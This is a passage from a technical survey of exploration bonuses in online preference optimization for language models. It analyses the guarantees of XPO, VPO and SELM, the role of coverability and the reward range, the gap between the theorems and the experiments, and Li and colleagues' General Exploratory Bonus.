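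*Relating new responses to old data.* The prediction error concerns responses from $\pi^{(t)}$, but XPO computed $\pi^{(t)}$ from pairs that earlier policies had produced. Coverability connects them. Let $\mu$ be the distribution that covers all of $\Pi$ best, and call a response familiar once the earlier policies' probabilities for it add up to at least $C_{\text{cov}}\,\mu(y)$. A single policy can give a response at most $C_{\text{cov}}\,\mu(y)$. The probability that all policies together spend on it before it becomes familiar is therefore at most twice that amount. Summed over all responses, the total is at most $2C_{\text{cov}}$, however long training runs. On familiar responses, a policy that was accurate on past pairs can't be very wrong on new ones. Combining both cases gives

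$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[D_t]\big)^2}{\max\{V_{\max}^2,\;(t-1)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{past}}[D_t^2]\}} \;\lesssim\; C_{\text{cov}}\log T,$$

where "new" refers to pairs with a response from $\pi^{(t)}$ and "past" to the pairs of earlier rounds.

*What the loss controls.* For any $\eta>0$, this inequality leads to a bound on the average shortfall of the form

$$\frac{C_{\text{cov}}\log T}{\eta T} + \eta V_{\max}^2 + \frac1T\sum_{t}\left\{\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi^{(t)}}{\pi^*}\right] + \frac{\eta(t-1)}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{past}}[D_t^2]\right\}.$$

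The braces contain the value gap and the squared error on past pairs, both of which are zero for $\pi^*$. XPO's loss is a sampled version of the same sum, with the bonus in place of the value gap and the DPO loss in place of the squared error.

The optimism argument assumes that $\pi^*$ belongs to $\Pi$. XPO picks the policy in $\Pi$ with the lowest total loss, so the total loss of $\pi^{(t)}$ is no higher than that of $\pi^*$. This means $\pi^{(t)}$ can understate the best attainable value only if it fits the comparisons better than the true reward does.

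*Concentration.* Only luck can produce such a fit. With high probability, no policy in $\Pi$ has a DPO loss lower than that of $\pi^*$ by more than about $2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)$, and the possible advantage is smaller for policies with larger errors on the data. Xie and colleagues obtain

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi^{(t)}}{\pi^*}\right] + s\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{past}}[D_t^2] \;\lesssim\; \frac{\log(|\Pi|T/\delta)}{t-1} + \frac{\alpha V_{\max}}{\beta}\sqrt{\frac{\log(|\Pi|T/\delta)}{t-1}},$$

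with $s = \big(8(R_{\max}+V_{\max})\,e^{2R_{\max}}\big)^{-2}$. The square root on the right is there because the bonus uses a sample of reference responses instead of the exact average.

*The choice of α.* Setting $\eta=\beta s/(\alpha T)$ and adding everything up leaves

$$\text{average shortfall} \;\lesssim\; \frac{\alpha\,C_{\text{cov}}\log T}{\beta s} + \frac{\beta\log(|\Pi|T/\delta)\log T}{\alpha T} + V_{\max}\sqrt{\frac{\log(|\Pi|T/\delta)}{T}}.$$

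A large $\alpha$ makes the policy fit the data less closely, and a small $\alpha$ leaves the value gap uncontrolled. The theorem uses the $\alpha$ that balances these two effects. With that choice, $\beta$ cancels, so the bound has no explicit factor of $e^{1/\beta}$.

### What coverability measures

Coverability asks how well one distribution could cover every policy in the class at once:

$$C_{\text{cov}}(\Pi)=\min_{\mu}\;\max_{x,\,y,\,\pi\in\Pi}\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}.$$

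Reference coverage is the same ratio with $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ in place of the best $\mu$. It is at least $C_{\text{cov}}$ and, by the assumption on log-ratios, at most $e^{V_{\max}/\beta}$. In the two-response example where online DPO gets stuck, $C_{\text{cov}}$ is at most 2, but reference coverage at $\beta=0.01$ is about 270,000. Guarantees for passive exploration depend on reference coverage, whereas XPO's depends only on $C_{\text{cov}}$.

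Whether this helps with text depends on the class. For a single prompt, the best $\mu$ gives each response a probability proportional to the largest that any policy gives it, so

$$C_{\text{cov}}=\sum_y \max_{\pi\in\Pi}\pi(y\mid x).$$

Suppose that the responses fall into 50 kinds, and that policies differ only in how much probability they give to each kind. The sum is then at most 50, even if there are billions of responses. At the other extreme, let $\Pi$ contain every policy that satisfies the limit on log-ratios. Some policy in the class then raises any given response by the full factor $e^{V_{\max}/\beta}$. If every response is so rare under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ that even this leaves its probability below one, as is typical for long text, the sum comes to about

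$$\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{V_{\max}/\beta}=e^{V_{\max}/\beta}.$$

In that case $C_{\text{cov}}$ is as large as reference coverage, and XPO's guarantee depends exponentially on $1/\beta$ after all. With $V_{\max}=2$ and $\beta=0.1$, the factor $\sqrt{C_{\text{cov}}}$ is 22,000.

XPO's theoretical advantage therefore depends on how the network generalizes. If raising the probability of one good answer also raises the probability of the many answers that resemble it, the policies in $\Pi$ are strongly correlated and $C_{\text{cov}}$ may be small. If training can raise the probability of almost any string on its own, $C_{\text{cov}}$ is huge. Language models are probably somewhere in between, but none of the three papers estimates coverability, or SELM's $d_P$, for a real model.

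The more general form of XPO's theorem replaces coverability with the sequential extrapolation coefficient, the largest value that the sum over new and past errors can take. For log-linear policies with $d$ features, this coefficient is of order $d$, even where $C_{\text{cov}}$ is exponentially large. XPO's shortfall is then of order $R_{\max}e^{2R_{\max}}\,d/\sqrt T$. So with linear rewards, the setting of VPO's theorem, XPO's bound has no factor exponential in $1/\beta$, unlike VPO's.

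### Why the reward range enters exponentially

The logistic function is nearly flat for large reward gaps. Its slope is 0.25 at a gap of 0, about 0.0066 at a gap of 5, and 0.000045 at a gap of 10. Annotators prefer the better response 99.33% of the time at a gap of 5 and 99.75% at a gap of 6, so telling these two gaps apart takes about 50 times as many comparisons as telling a gap of 0 from a gap of 1.

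The analysis of any of these methods needs accurate reward estimates, but the data contain only preferences. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* shows that the error in the reward is roughly the error in the preference probability divided by the slope of the logistic function at the true reward gap. The same paper argues that the loss of accuracy in this conversion is a weakness of the algorithms and not just of their analysis, because comparisons with weak reference responses carry little information. At a reward gap of 5, the weaker response is preferred in only about one comparison in 150.

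Xie and colleagues do the conversion with a lemma. If $|a|\le V_{\max}$ and $|b|\le R_{\max}$, with $R_{\max}\ge 1$, then

$$|a-b| \le 8(V_{\max}+R_{\max})\,e^{2R_{\max}}\,|\sigma(a)-\sigma(b)|.$$

Here $b$ is the true gap and $a$ is the policy's estimate of it. The exponent has a 2 because the proof uses the slope at $2R_{\max}$ to allow for estimates that overshoot.

Much of this exponent looks avoidable. The proof bounds the Hellinger distance, which measures how easily two distributions can be told apart from data, then replaces it with the difference between the two preference probabilities. This discards information near 0% and 100%, where a small difference is much easier to detect than near 50%. Keeping the Hellinger distance to the end would give a factor of $e^{R_{\max}/2}$ instead of $e^{2R_{\max}}$, or about 12 instead of 22,000 at $R_{\max}=5$, though the factor would still grow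 exponentially with $R_{\max}$.

Xie and colleagues describe exponential dependence on the reward range as intrinsic to the Bradley-Terry model, and say that all earlier guarantees have it. A later method, SE-POPO, has a bound that is polynomial in the reward range, so the exponential dependence does not come from the model alone.

In VPO's exponent, the $2C$ comes from the slope of the logistic function, as in XPO, and the $C/\beta$ comes from drawing both responses from the current policy. The proof needs small errors on pairs with one response from $\pi_{\text{cal}}$, but VPO collects no such pairs. The proof therefore assumes that the current policy sometimes produces the responses that $\pi_{\text{cal}}$ would, though these may be $e^{2C/\beta}$ times less likely under the current policy than under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The bound contains the square root of this factor, $e^{C/\beta}$.

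### What the model and the annotators must satisfy

*The class contains the best policy.* For a language model, this means some setting of the weights reproduces $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r^*/\beta}/Z$ exactly. Xie and colleagues call it a minimal assumption. It requires more than recognizing good responses, because the best policy has to choose each token in view of everything that could follow. Suppose the prompt is the product of two large primes, and a response has reward 1 if it consists of the two factors and 0 otherwise. An annotator can check an answer by multiplying, but with a small enough $\beta$, the best policy writes down the factors at once nearly every time, which a network of practical size probably cannot do. Without $\pi^*$ in the class, the optimism step has nothing to compare $\pi^{(t)}$ with. A version of the guarantee for the best policy in the class would need an extra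 error term that would not shrink as data accumulate.

*Log-ratios are bounded.* This assumption keeps the bonus from diverging to minus infinity. XPO's bound grows only in proportion to $V_{\max}$, and developers can measure log-ratios during training. For log-linear policies, Xie and colleagues expect $V_{\max}$ to be no larger than about $R_{\max}$. But a response's log-ratio is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios, so it can be large for long responses. If the log-probability of each token changes by 0.1 on average, in the same direction, a 500-token response has a log-ratio of 50, which is an implicit reward of 5 at $\beta=0.1$.

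*Rewards are linear.* Only VPO's theorem requires this. For a language model, it most naturally means that $\phi$ is the last layer of a frozen network and training adjusts one weight per feature. Actual fine-tuning also changes the features, which may make exploration easier or harder, and VPO's theorem does not cover that case.

The regret guarantees assume that all annotators follow one Bradley-Terry reward. Suppose half of the annotators rate responses A, B and C at 6, 3 and 0, and the other half rate all three equally. Each group follows the Bradley-Terry model, but the mixture does not. A beats B 73% of the time, and B beats C 73% of the time. A single reward that fits these two figures predicts that A beats C 88% of the time, but the true figure is 75%. No policy fits all three comparisons, even with more data.

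Automatic annotators can also break the assumption. If a ranking model always returns the same winner for a given pair, the preference probability is 0 or 1. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this requires an infinite reward gap, so $R_{\max}$ is infinite and XPO's bound is meaningless. DPO can still train on such labels, often successfully.

### Finding the global minimum

The theorems count comparisons, not computing time, and they assume that each round ends with the exact minimizer of the loss. Log-linear policies show why this is hard. Write $\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\langle\phi(x,y),\theta\rangle/\beta+\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)-\log Z_\theta(x)$. In the DPO loss the normalizing term $\log Z_\theta$ cancels between the two responses, which leaves ordinary logistic regression, a convex problem. The bonus contains one response at a time, so $-\log Z_\theta$ remains, and this function is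 concave. Its curvature, including the weight $\alpha$, is

$$-\frac{\alpha}{\beta^2}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\phi(x,y)\big].$$

If $\alpha$ is proportional to $\beta$, as in XPO's theorem, the downward curvature grows like $1/\beta$ for a given spread of features. The DPO loss curves upwards where comparisons are plentiful, and may outweigh this downward curvature. The bonus alone determines the shape of the loss where there are no comparisons, and the loss can then have several minima, as in the three-response example.

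Xie and colleagues say that the objective becomes convex when $\beta$ is at least as large as the reward range, though it must still curve slightly downwards in directions that no comparison constrains. They also say that as $\beta$ goes to zero, with a suitable $\alpha$, it becomes the standard objective for global optimism in reinforcement learning, where the learner searches all value functions that fit the data for the one with the highest value. Theorists have shown that such algorithms, which require solving constrained, nonconvex, nondifferentiable problems, are computationally intractable in general.

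XPO's loss at least has a gradient, so developers can run ordinary training on it, but the theorem gives no guarantee for what gradient descent finds. If the average loss per comparison stays above the global minimum by an amount $g$, the proof's bound on the shortfall grows by $(\beta/\alpha)\,g$. In their first round, Xie and colleagues used $\beta=0.1$ and $\alpha=0.00001$, so an excess of 0.0001 could add 1 to the bound. The bonus has so little weight in the loss that ordinary training error can easily hide its effect.

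### Setting α and choosing a policy

The recommended $\alpha$ depends on the reward range, the coverability or the number of features, the size of the class and the number of rounds. A developer knows the number of rounds and can measure $V_{\max}$, but has no good way to find the other quantities in advance. With $V_{\max}=R_{\max}$, raising the reward range from 1 to 5 lowers XPO's recommended $\alpha$ by a factor of 15,000. An $\alpha$ that is ten times too large or too small makes the part of the bound that depends on $\alpha$ about five times larger. In practice developers tune $\alpha$ by trial and error, and Cen and colleagues leave rules for setting it without prior information to future work.

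XPO also has to identify its best policy from validation data, but annotators compare responses and do not report rewards. A developer could measure each policy's win rate against a common opponent, but this can rank the policies incorrectly. Suppose one policy's responses always have a reward 1 higher than the opponent's, while another's are 6 higher half the time and 2 lower otherwise. The second policy has twice the average advantage but wins only 56% of comparisons, while the first wins 73%. Returning the policy from a random round would avoid this problem and keep the same guarantee in expectation, because the proof bounds the average over rounds. The proof gives no guarantee for the last policy, which developers usually keep.

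### How the experiments differ from the theorems

The table lists the main departures in the language-model experiments.

| Method | The theorem assumes | The experiments used |
|---|---|---|
| XPO | Many rounds with one new pair each | Three rounds of roughly 20,000 prompts |
| XPO | One response per pair from a fixed policy | Both responses from the current model |
| XPO | One value of $\alpha$ throughout | 0.00001, then 0.000005, then 0 |
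| XPO | The exact minimizer of the loss | Two passes over the data in each round |
| VPO | A fixed calibration policy | Rejected responses, which change during training |
| VPO | The exact minimizer over all comparisons so far | Gradient steps on new pairs, with stored pairs for the bonus, in the summarization runs |
| SELM | All earlier comparisons, with one response from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ | One portion of the dataset per round, with the best and worst of three responses |
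| SELM | The same reference policy throughout the proof | A new reference policy after each round |

Some of these changes are harmless. XPO's last round had no bonus, but no data collection followed it, so exploration would have been useless. Xie and colleagues also clipped the log-ratios in the bonus at ±500 to mimic the assumption on $V_{\max}$. At $\beta=0.1$, this allows implicit rewards with magnitudes up to 50, and the clipping doesn't apply to the DPO loss.

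The change in XPO's sampling is more serious. Xie and colleagues specify in their appendix, but not in their main description, that both responses came from the current model and that the bonus lowered the probability of the responses in those same pairs. This sampling matches the theorem only in the first round, when the current model is $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. From the second round on, the bound in terms of coverability no longer applies, and exploration can stop at small $\beta$, as in the earlier example with responses A and C.

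Using three large rounds instead of many small ones also weakens the guarantee, although Xie and colleagues say that it still holds. Cen and colleagues state that collecting $M$ pairs per round divides VPO's regret bound by $\sqrt M$. Larger batches reduce the error from noisy labels, but the coverability bound depends on the number of rounds, because a policy can discover something unfamiliar only after an update. Even if each round revealed the exact preferences for every pair it could produce, the bound on the shortfall would still be of order $V_{\max}\sqrt{C_{\text{cov}}\log T/T}$. This is not small after three rounds, since $C_{\text{cov}}$ is at least 1. VPO's proof contains a similar term that does not depend on $M$. With three rounds, thousands of features and $C=1$, that term alone is $C$ per round, half of the largest possible reward gap. VPO's summarization runs, with 5,000 steps,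 are closer to the theory in this respect.

The bandit simulations of Cen and colleagues come closest to the theorems' conditions. One used linear rewards, 50 possible responses, and $\pi_{\text{cal}}=\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and approximated the minimization with 20 gradient steps per round. With a suitable $\alpha$, VPO had slightly higher regret than plain maximum likelihood in the first 100 rounds but lower total regret by the end. But $\beta$ was 5 in this simulation and 1 in a simpler one with ten responses. For $C=1$, the factor $e^{C/\beta}$ is only 1.2 or 2.7, so the simulations do not test VPO at the small $\beta$ where its guarantee breaks down.

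## Whether the bonus is optimistic

Li and colleagues argue that the bonus behind VPO and SELM does not produce optimism. They say it has no effect on the policy under the usual KL penalty, and pulls the policy back toward the reference policy under several other penalties. They are right about the formula they analyse, but it omits the step that VPO and SELM use to fix the zero point of the reward. With that step included, the bonus pushes the policy away from the reference policy. Their criterion for optimism also has a weakness, because a bonus can meet it and still make untested responses rarer. Li and colleagues first posted the critique in September 2025 and published it at ICLR 2026.

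### The optimism condition

Li and colleagues subtract the bonus from the DPO loss, so training tries to make the bonus large. Let $B$ stand for the bonus with this sign. For SELM's derived loss, it is $B=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\log\pi(y\mid x)]$. They call a bonus optimistic if, for every prompt and response,

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial \pi_s(y\mid x)}\left(\frac{\partial B}{\partial \pi(y\mid x)}\right)<0.$$

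Here $\pi_s$ is the typical sampling policy, which combines all the policies that have produced responses so far. The inner derivative measures how strongly the bonus pushes up the probability of $y$, and the condition requires a stronger push for responses that $\pi_s$ produces less often. Nobody can compute $\pi_s$ directly, so Li and colleagues use $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ in its place throughout their proofs.

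SELM's bonus meets this condition. Its inner derivative is $-\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi$, whose derivative with respect to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is $-\beta/\pi$, which is negative. For example, if two responses each have probability 0.10 under the current policy, and 0.05 and 0.20 under the reference policy, their inner derivatives are $-0.5\beta$ and $-2\beta$, so the bonus grows when probability moves from the second response to the first. The critique therefore concerns the derivation of the bonus, which starts from the best attainable value $J^\star(r)$.

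### How the bonus disappears

Lemma 3.1 states that the reward estimate that minimizes the ordinary loss $\ell(r)$ leads to the same set of policies as the one that minimizes $\ell(r)-\alpha J^\star(r)$.

The proof begins with the closed form of the best value,

$$J^\star(r)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\Big[\beta\log\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\Big].$$

It then replaces the reward with the implicit reward $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which turns the exponential into $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

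$$J^\star=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\Big[\beta\log\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big]=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\Big[\beta\log\sum_y\pi(y\mid x)\Big]=0.$$

The bonus is zero for every policy, and only the DPO loss remains.

The algebra is correct, but the substitution hides a choice. Comparisons fix a reward only up to a constant for each prompt, so the rewards that belong to a policy $\pi$ are $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})+c(x)$ for any $c(x)$. With the constant kept in, $J^\star$ equals the average of $c(x)$ and the loss becomes

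$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi)-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}[c(x)].$$

The second term does not contain $\pi$. If $c$ is free, larger constants always lower the loss, so the loss has no minimum and the lemma's second reward estimate does not exist. If $c$ is fixed at zero, as in the proof, the bonus is constant. In both cases, the bonus has no effect on the policy. Cen and colleagues pointed out the same problem in 2024 and solved it by restricting the rewards.

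### What the zero point changes

VPO admits only rewards that average zero under $\pi_{\text{cal}}$. The constant then has to offset the average log-ratio, so it depends on the policy after all:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}[c(x)]=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho,\;y\sim\pi_{\text{cal}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

In SELM, Zhang and colleagues subtract the reference policy's average reward, which removes $c(x)$ and leaves $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$. This term is zero at the reference policy and positive otherwise. In XPO, Xie and colleagues in effect set the zero point using the true reward of a reference response, which does not depend on the policy.

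Li and colleagues also give an intuitive version of their argument: the KL penalty keeps the best policy near $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so an estimate chosen to make $J^\star$ high increases it most by raising the rewards of responses that are already common. This is partly right, because a small increase in $r(x,y)$ raises $J^\star$ in proportion to $\pi_r(y\mid x)$. In the earlier example, responses A, B and C have reference probabilities of 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01. If all rewards start at zero, raising the reward of A increases $J^\star$ 60 times as fast as raising the reward of C. Subtracting the average reward changes the rate to $\pi_r(y\mid x)-\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$. This is zero for all three responses at the start, and later it is positive for any response that is more likely under the new policy than under the reference policy.

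The table shows how much the choice of zero point matters. As before, annotators have split evenly between A and B and have never seen C, so the DPO loss is the same in every column. The entries are values of $J^\star$ in units of $\beta$, and training pushes toward the highest.

| What fixes the zero point | C at 0.0005 | C at 0.01 (reference) | C at 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $c(x)=0$, as in Lemma 3.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
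| Average reward under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is zero | 0.02 | 0 | 0.18 |
| Reward of A is zero | −0.01 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Highest reward is zero | −0.01 | 0 | −3.00 |

If the highest reward is always zero, $J^\star$ is largest when all rewards are equal, and the same formula keeps the policy at $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. With preference data, the choice of zero point therefore determines whether favouring rewards with a high attainable value leads to exploration.

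Li and colleagues acknowledge part of this in an appendix, where they note that SELM's subtraction leaves $-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\log\pi]$ after the main term has vanished. They say the implemented losses are effective because of such adaptations, and they count the implemented bonuses as special cases of their own framework. They therefore accept that the loss can encourage exploration, and the disagreement is mostly about how to justify it.

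Their objection to VPO is that the rejected responses used in its experiments do not satisfy the zero-average condition. This is only partly right, because one can shift the rewards to average zero under any fixed distribution, including the reference policy. The difficulty is that the rejected responses change during training, so the zero point moves with them.

### Penalties other than KL

The critique also covers penalties of the form $\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[f(w)]$, where $w=\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and $f$ is a convex function with $f(1)=0$. Lemma 3.2 concerns the α-divergences. To avoid confusion with the bonus weight, let $a$ be the number that selects a member of this family:

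$$f(w)=\frac{w^a-aw-(1-a)}{a(a-1)},\qquad 0\le a\le 1.$$

As $a \to 1$, this gives the usual KL penalty. At $a=0$ it gives the forward KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, and at $a=\tfrac12$ it gives a multiple of the squared Hellinger distance.

As long as every response keeps some probability, the best policy for a reward satisfies $r=\beta f'(w)+c(x)$. The constant is again free. (Li and colleagues use a normalizing factor instead, which is equivalent only for KL, but they then cancel it, so the result is the same as setting $c(x)=0$.) For one prompt, substituting this reward into the best value gives

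$$J^\star=\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[wf'(w)-f(w)\big]=\frac{\beta}{a}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[w^a-1\big].$$

Its derivative with respect to $\pi(y\mid x)$ is $\beta(\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi)^{1-a}$. For $a<1$ this grows with $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is the opposite of what the optimism condition requires. The whole expression is also highest when $\pi=\pi_{\text{ref}}$. With the forward KL penalty it becomes $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, which is SELM's bonus with the sign reversed. VPO uses this version to enforce caution on a fixed dataset. So substituting the implicit reward for one of these penalties directly into $J^\star$ would produce a bonus that discourages exploration.

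Subtracting the average reward under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ repairs this too. The bonus becomes

$$\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[(w-1)f'(w)-f(w)\big].$$

A convex function lies above its tangent lines, so the expression in brackets is never negative. It is zero at $w=1$, so the bonus is lowest at the reference policy. SELM's adaptation does extend beyond KL and loses only its simple logarithmic form, although Li and colleagues say in their appendix that it cannot extend.

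In Theorem 3.3, Li and colleagues claim more broadly that the uncalibrated bonus makes the policy coincide with $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ whenever $wf''(w)$ is monotone. The proof shows that the slope of the bonus is zero only at $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, but this could be a minimum or a maximum. If $wf''(w)$ decreases, as for α-divergences with $a<1$ and the Jensen–Shannon divergence, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the maximum and the theorem holds. If it increases, as for the Pearson $\chi^2$ divergence, $f(w)=(w-1)^2/2$, which Li and colleagues list among their examples, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the minimum. The bonus for Pearson $\chi^2$ is $\tfrac{\beta}{2}\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[w^2-1]$, and maximizing it drives the policy away from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

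The next table compares the two versions in the three-response example. Each entry is the change in the bonus, in units of $\beta$, when C rises from 0.01 to 0.20.

| Penalty | Constant set to zero | Average reward subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | −0.18 | 0.04 |
| Hellinger | −0.13 | 0.08 |
| KL | 0 | 0.18 |
| Pearson $\chi^2$ | 1.82 | 1.82 |

Explicit confidence bounds avoid the question of the zero point. *$f$-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) describes an algorithm that fits a reward to all past comparisons, adds a confidence bonus, and computes the best policy for the sum. The bonus varies with how uncertain each response's reward is, so removing a constant does not cancel it.

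### Rare responses and uncertain ones

Optimism in the usual sense depends on which rewards still fit the data, but Li and colleagues' condition does not depend on the data. Once $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ replaces $\pi_s$, the condition depends only on how likely the reference policy was to generate a response.

Suppose annotators have compared C with A a thousand times and rejected C in 990 of them. The reference probability of C is still 0.01, so the condition still requires the same extra push for C. The algorithm may still work, because the DPO loss would outweigh the push, but sensible exploration then depends on both terms of the loss, and the condition covers only one. The condition can also give an untested response too little push, as in the earlier case where annotators compared only B with C and never tested A, the most common response.

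The original $\pi_s$ would be a better measure. The expected number of times a response has appeared after $t$ rounds is proportional to $\pi_s$, and such counts determine the width of the margin in an upper confidence bound. Even correct counts would not reflect what a network learns from similar text. A light rewording of a well-tested answer may never have appeared, yet its reward is nearly known. A random string of characters is also extremely rare, and annotators would almost certainly reject it.

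A bonus can instead use the comparisons collected so far. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) builds one from a radius for each pair of responses, which measures how uncertain the difference between their rewards remains after those comparisons.

### Probabilities that have to sum to one

The optimism condition has a mathematical problem as well. It differentiates with respect to one probability at a time, as if $\pi(y\mid x)$ could rise without any other probability falling. Consider the bonus

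$$B=-\Big(\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\Big)\Big(\sum_y\pi(y\mid x)\Big).$$

Both sums equal one, so $B$ is −1 for every policy and cannot affect training. But its mixed derivative is −1 for every response, so it still meets the condition. Whether a bonus counts as optimistic can therefore depend on which formula is used to write it.

For bonuses that do affect training, the condition does not determine whether the bonus will initially move probability toward rare responses or away from them. The condition compares responses that have the same current probability but different reference probabilities. No such responses exist at the start of training, because each response's current probability equals its reference probability.

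### The General Exploratory Bonus

Li and colleagues propose a family of bonuses that meet their condition by design. They replace $r$ in $J^\star(r)$ with a modified reward $R$ that may also depend on $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, to offset the pull of the penalty. Writing $u=(f')^{-1}(R/\beta)$, they arrive at the General Exploratory Bonus (GEB):

$$B=\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho,\;y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[u\,f'(u)-f(u)\big].$$

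For the α-divergences this simplifies to $\tfrac{\beta}{a}\mathbb{E}[u^a-1]$. With the KL penalty, it is $\beta\,\mathbb{E}[u]$, apart from a constant. The full derivation also has a normalizing factor, which would make the KL version $\beta\log\mathbb{E}[u]$ for each prompt. Dropping the factor changes the weight of the bonus relative to the DPO loss, but not which policy maximizes the bonus for a prompt.

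A designer can choose any function $u$ of $\pi$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ that stays above $a$ and satisfies

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,u^{a-1}\,\frac{\partial u}{\partial\pi}\right)<0.$$

This inequality is the optimism condition written out for $B$. If $u$ depends on $\pi$ alone, the left-hand side becomes $u^{a-1}\,\partial u/\partial\pi$, so $u$ only has to decrease as $\pi$ grows.

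A linear choice is $u=1+a-\pi$. With the KL penalty, $u=2-\pi$ and the bonus is $-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\pi]$ plus a constant. Its slopes at the reference policy are $-0.60\beta$ for A, $-0.39\beta$ for B and $-0.01\beta$ for C, so training moves probability toward C from the first step. SELM's bonus has no slope at the reference policy when training uses the exact average.

Setting $u=1/\pi$ with the forward KL penalty gives $-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\log\pi]$, the same bonus as SELM's. With the KL penalty, it gives $\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[1/\pi]$, whose slope for each response is $-\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi^2$. At the reference policy, the slopes are $-1.7\beta$ for A, $-2.6\beta$ for B and $-100\beta$ for C. This bonus meets the optimism condition, but it pushes down the rare, untested response the most.

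The table gives the change in each bonus from its value at the reference policy, with the KL penalty and in units of $\beta$.

| Bonus | C at 0.0005 | C at 0.01 (reference) | C at 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\log\pi]$ (SELM) | 0.02 | 0 | 0.18 |
| $-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\pi]$ (linear) | −0.005 | 0 | 0.10 |
| $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[1/\pi]$ (reciprocal) | 19.0 | 0 | −0.47 |

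Li and colleagues describe the reciprocal bonus as a more conservative shift toward underexplored responses. When training uses the exact average, the bonus instead shifts away from them. But a sample of reference responses usually contains no C, and any of the three bonuses then lowers A and B and lets C rise. Although the reciprocal bonus doesn't meet the condition, it may still encourage exploration in practice because of this sampling.

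The earlier bonuses fit into the framework with the KL penalty and $u=1-\log\pi$, which gives the SELM and XPO term. For VPO, Li and colleagues use

$$u=1-\frac{\pi_{\text{cal}}}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\log\pi.$$

If $\pi_{\text{cal}}$ is the reference policy, this is the same function as before. If $\pi_{\text{cal}}$ is another fixed distribution, the left-hand side of the inequality is zero, so VPO's bonus does not meet the condition even though it belongs to the family. This is more a limitation of the condition than of VPO, whose regret bound allows for other choices of $\pi_{\text{cal}}$. Li and colleagues prove that GEB's bonus meets the condition but give no regret bound.

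Long responses have tiny probabilities, which makes both bonuses hard to use in practice. If a model gives each of 500 tokens a probability of 0.7, the whole response has a probability of about $10^{-77}$. The gradient of $-\pi$ then practically vanishes, and that of $1/\pi$ becomes extremely large. In one experiment with the KL penalty, Li and colleagues weighted the linear bonus by 50 and the reciprocal one by 0.05, but these weights could not compensate for factors of this size. Their code presumably uses a rescaled probability, such as an average per token, which the theorem does not directly cover.

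They also compute the bonus only on rejected responses, so that it does not lower the probability of preferred ones. They argue that this preserves optimism because rejected responses are unlikely under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. But the bonus lowers the probability of the responses it is computed on, so if rejected responses really were rare, it would make them rarer still. An annotator has also already judged every rejected response.

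## Later bonuses based on preference probabilities and data coverage

The 2024 bonuses favour a high attainable value, and the General Exploratory Bonus uses the reference policy to measure novelty. SE-POPO (2025) instead favours a high predicted chance of winning a comparison, and its guarantee no longer depends exponentially on the reward range. Count-based online preference optimization (COPO, January 2025) and DEPO (May 2026) measure how well the collected data cover a response. All three papers report higher scores than online DPO, but factors other than better exploration could explain much of the improvement.

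### Optimism about winning

SE-POPO pairs each response from the current policy with one from a second policy, the sampler $\pi_{\text{sam}}$. Training maximizes the log-likelihood of the comparisons plus the bonus

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho,\;y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\pi_{\text{sam}}}\big[\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y)-\hat r(x,y')\big)\big].$$

The expectation is the predicted win rate against the sampler, computed from the policy's implicit reward. It depends only on reward differences, so the method needs no rule for setting the reward's zero point. It also lies between 0 and 1, so training cannot increase the bonus without limit.

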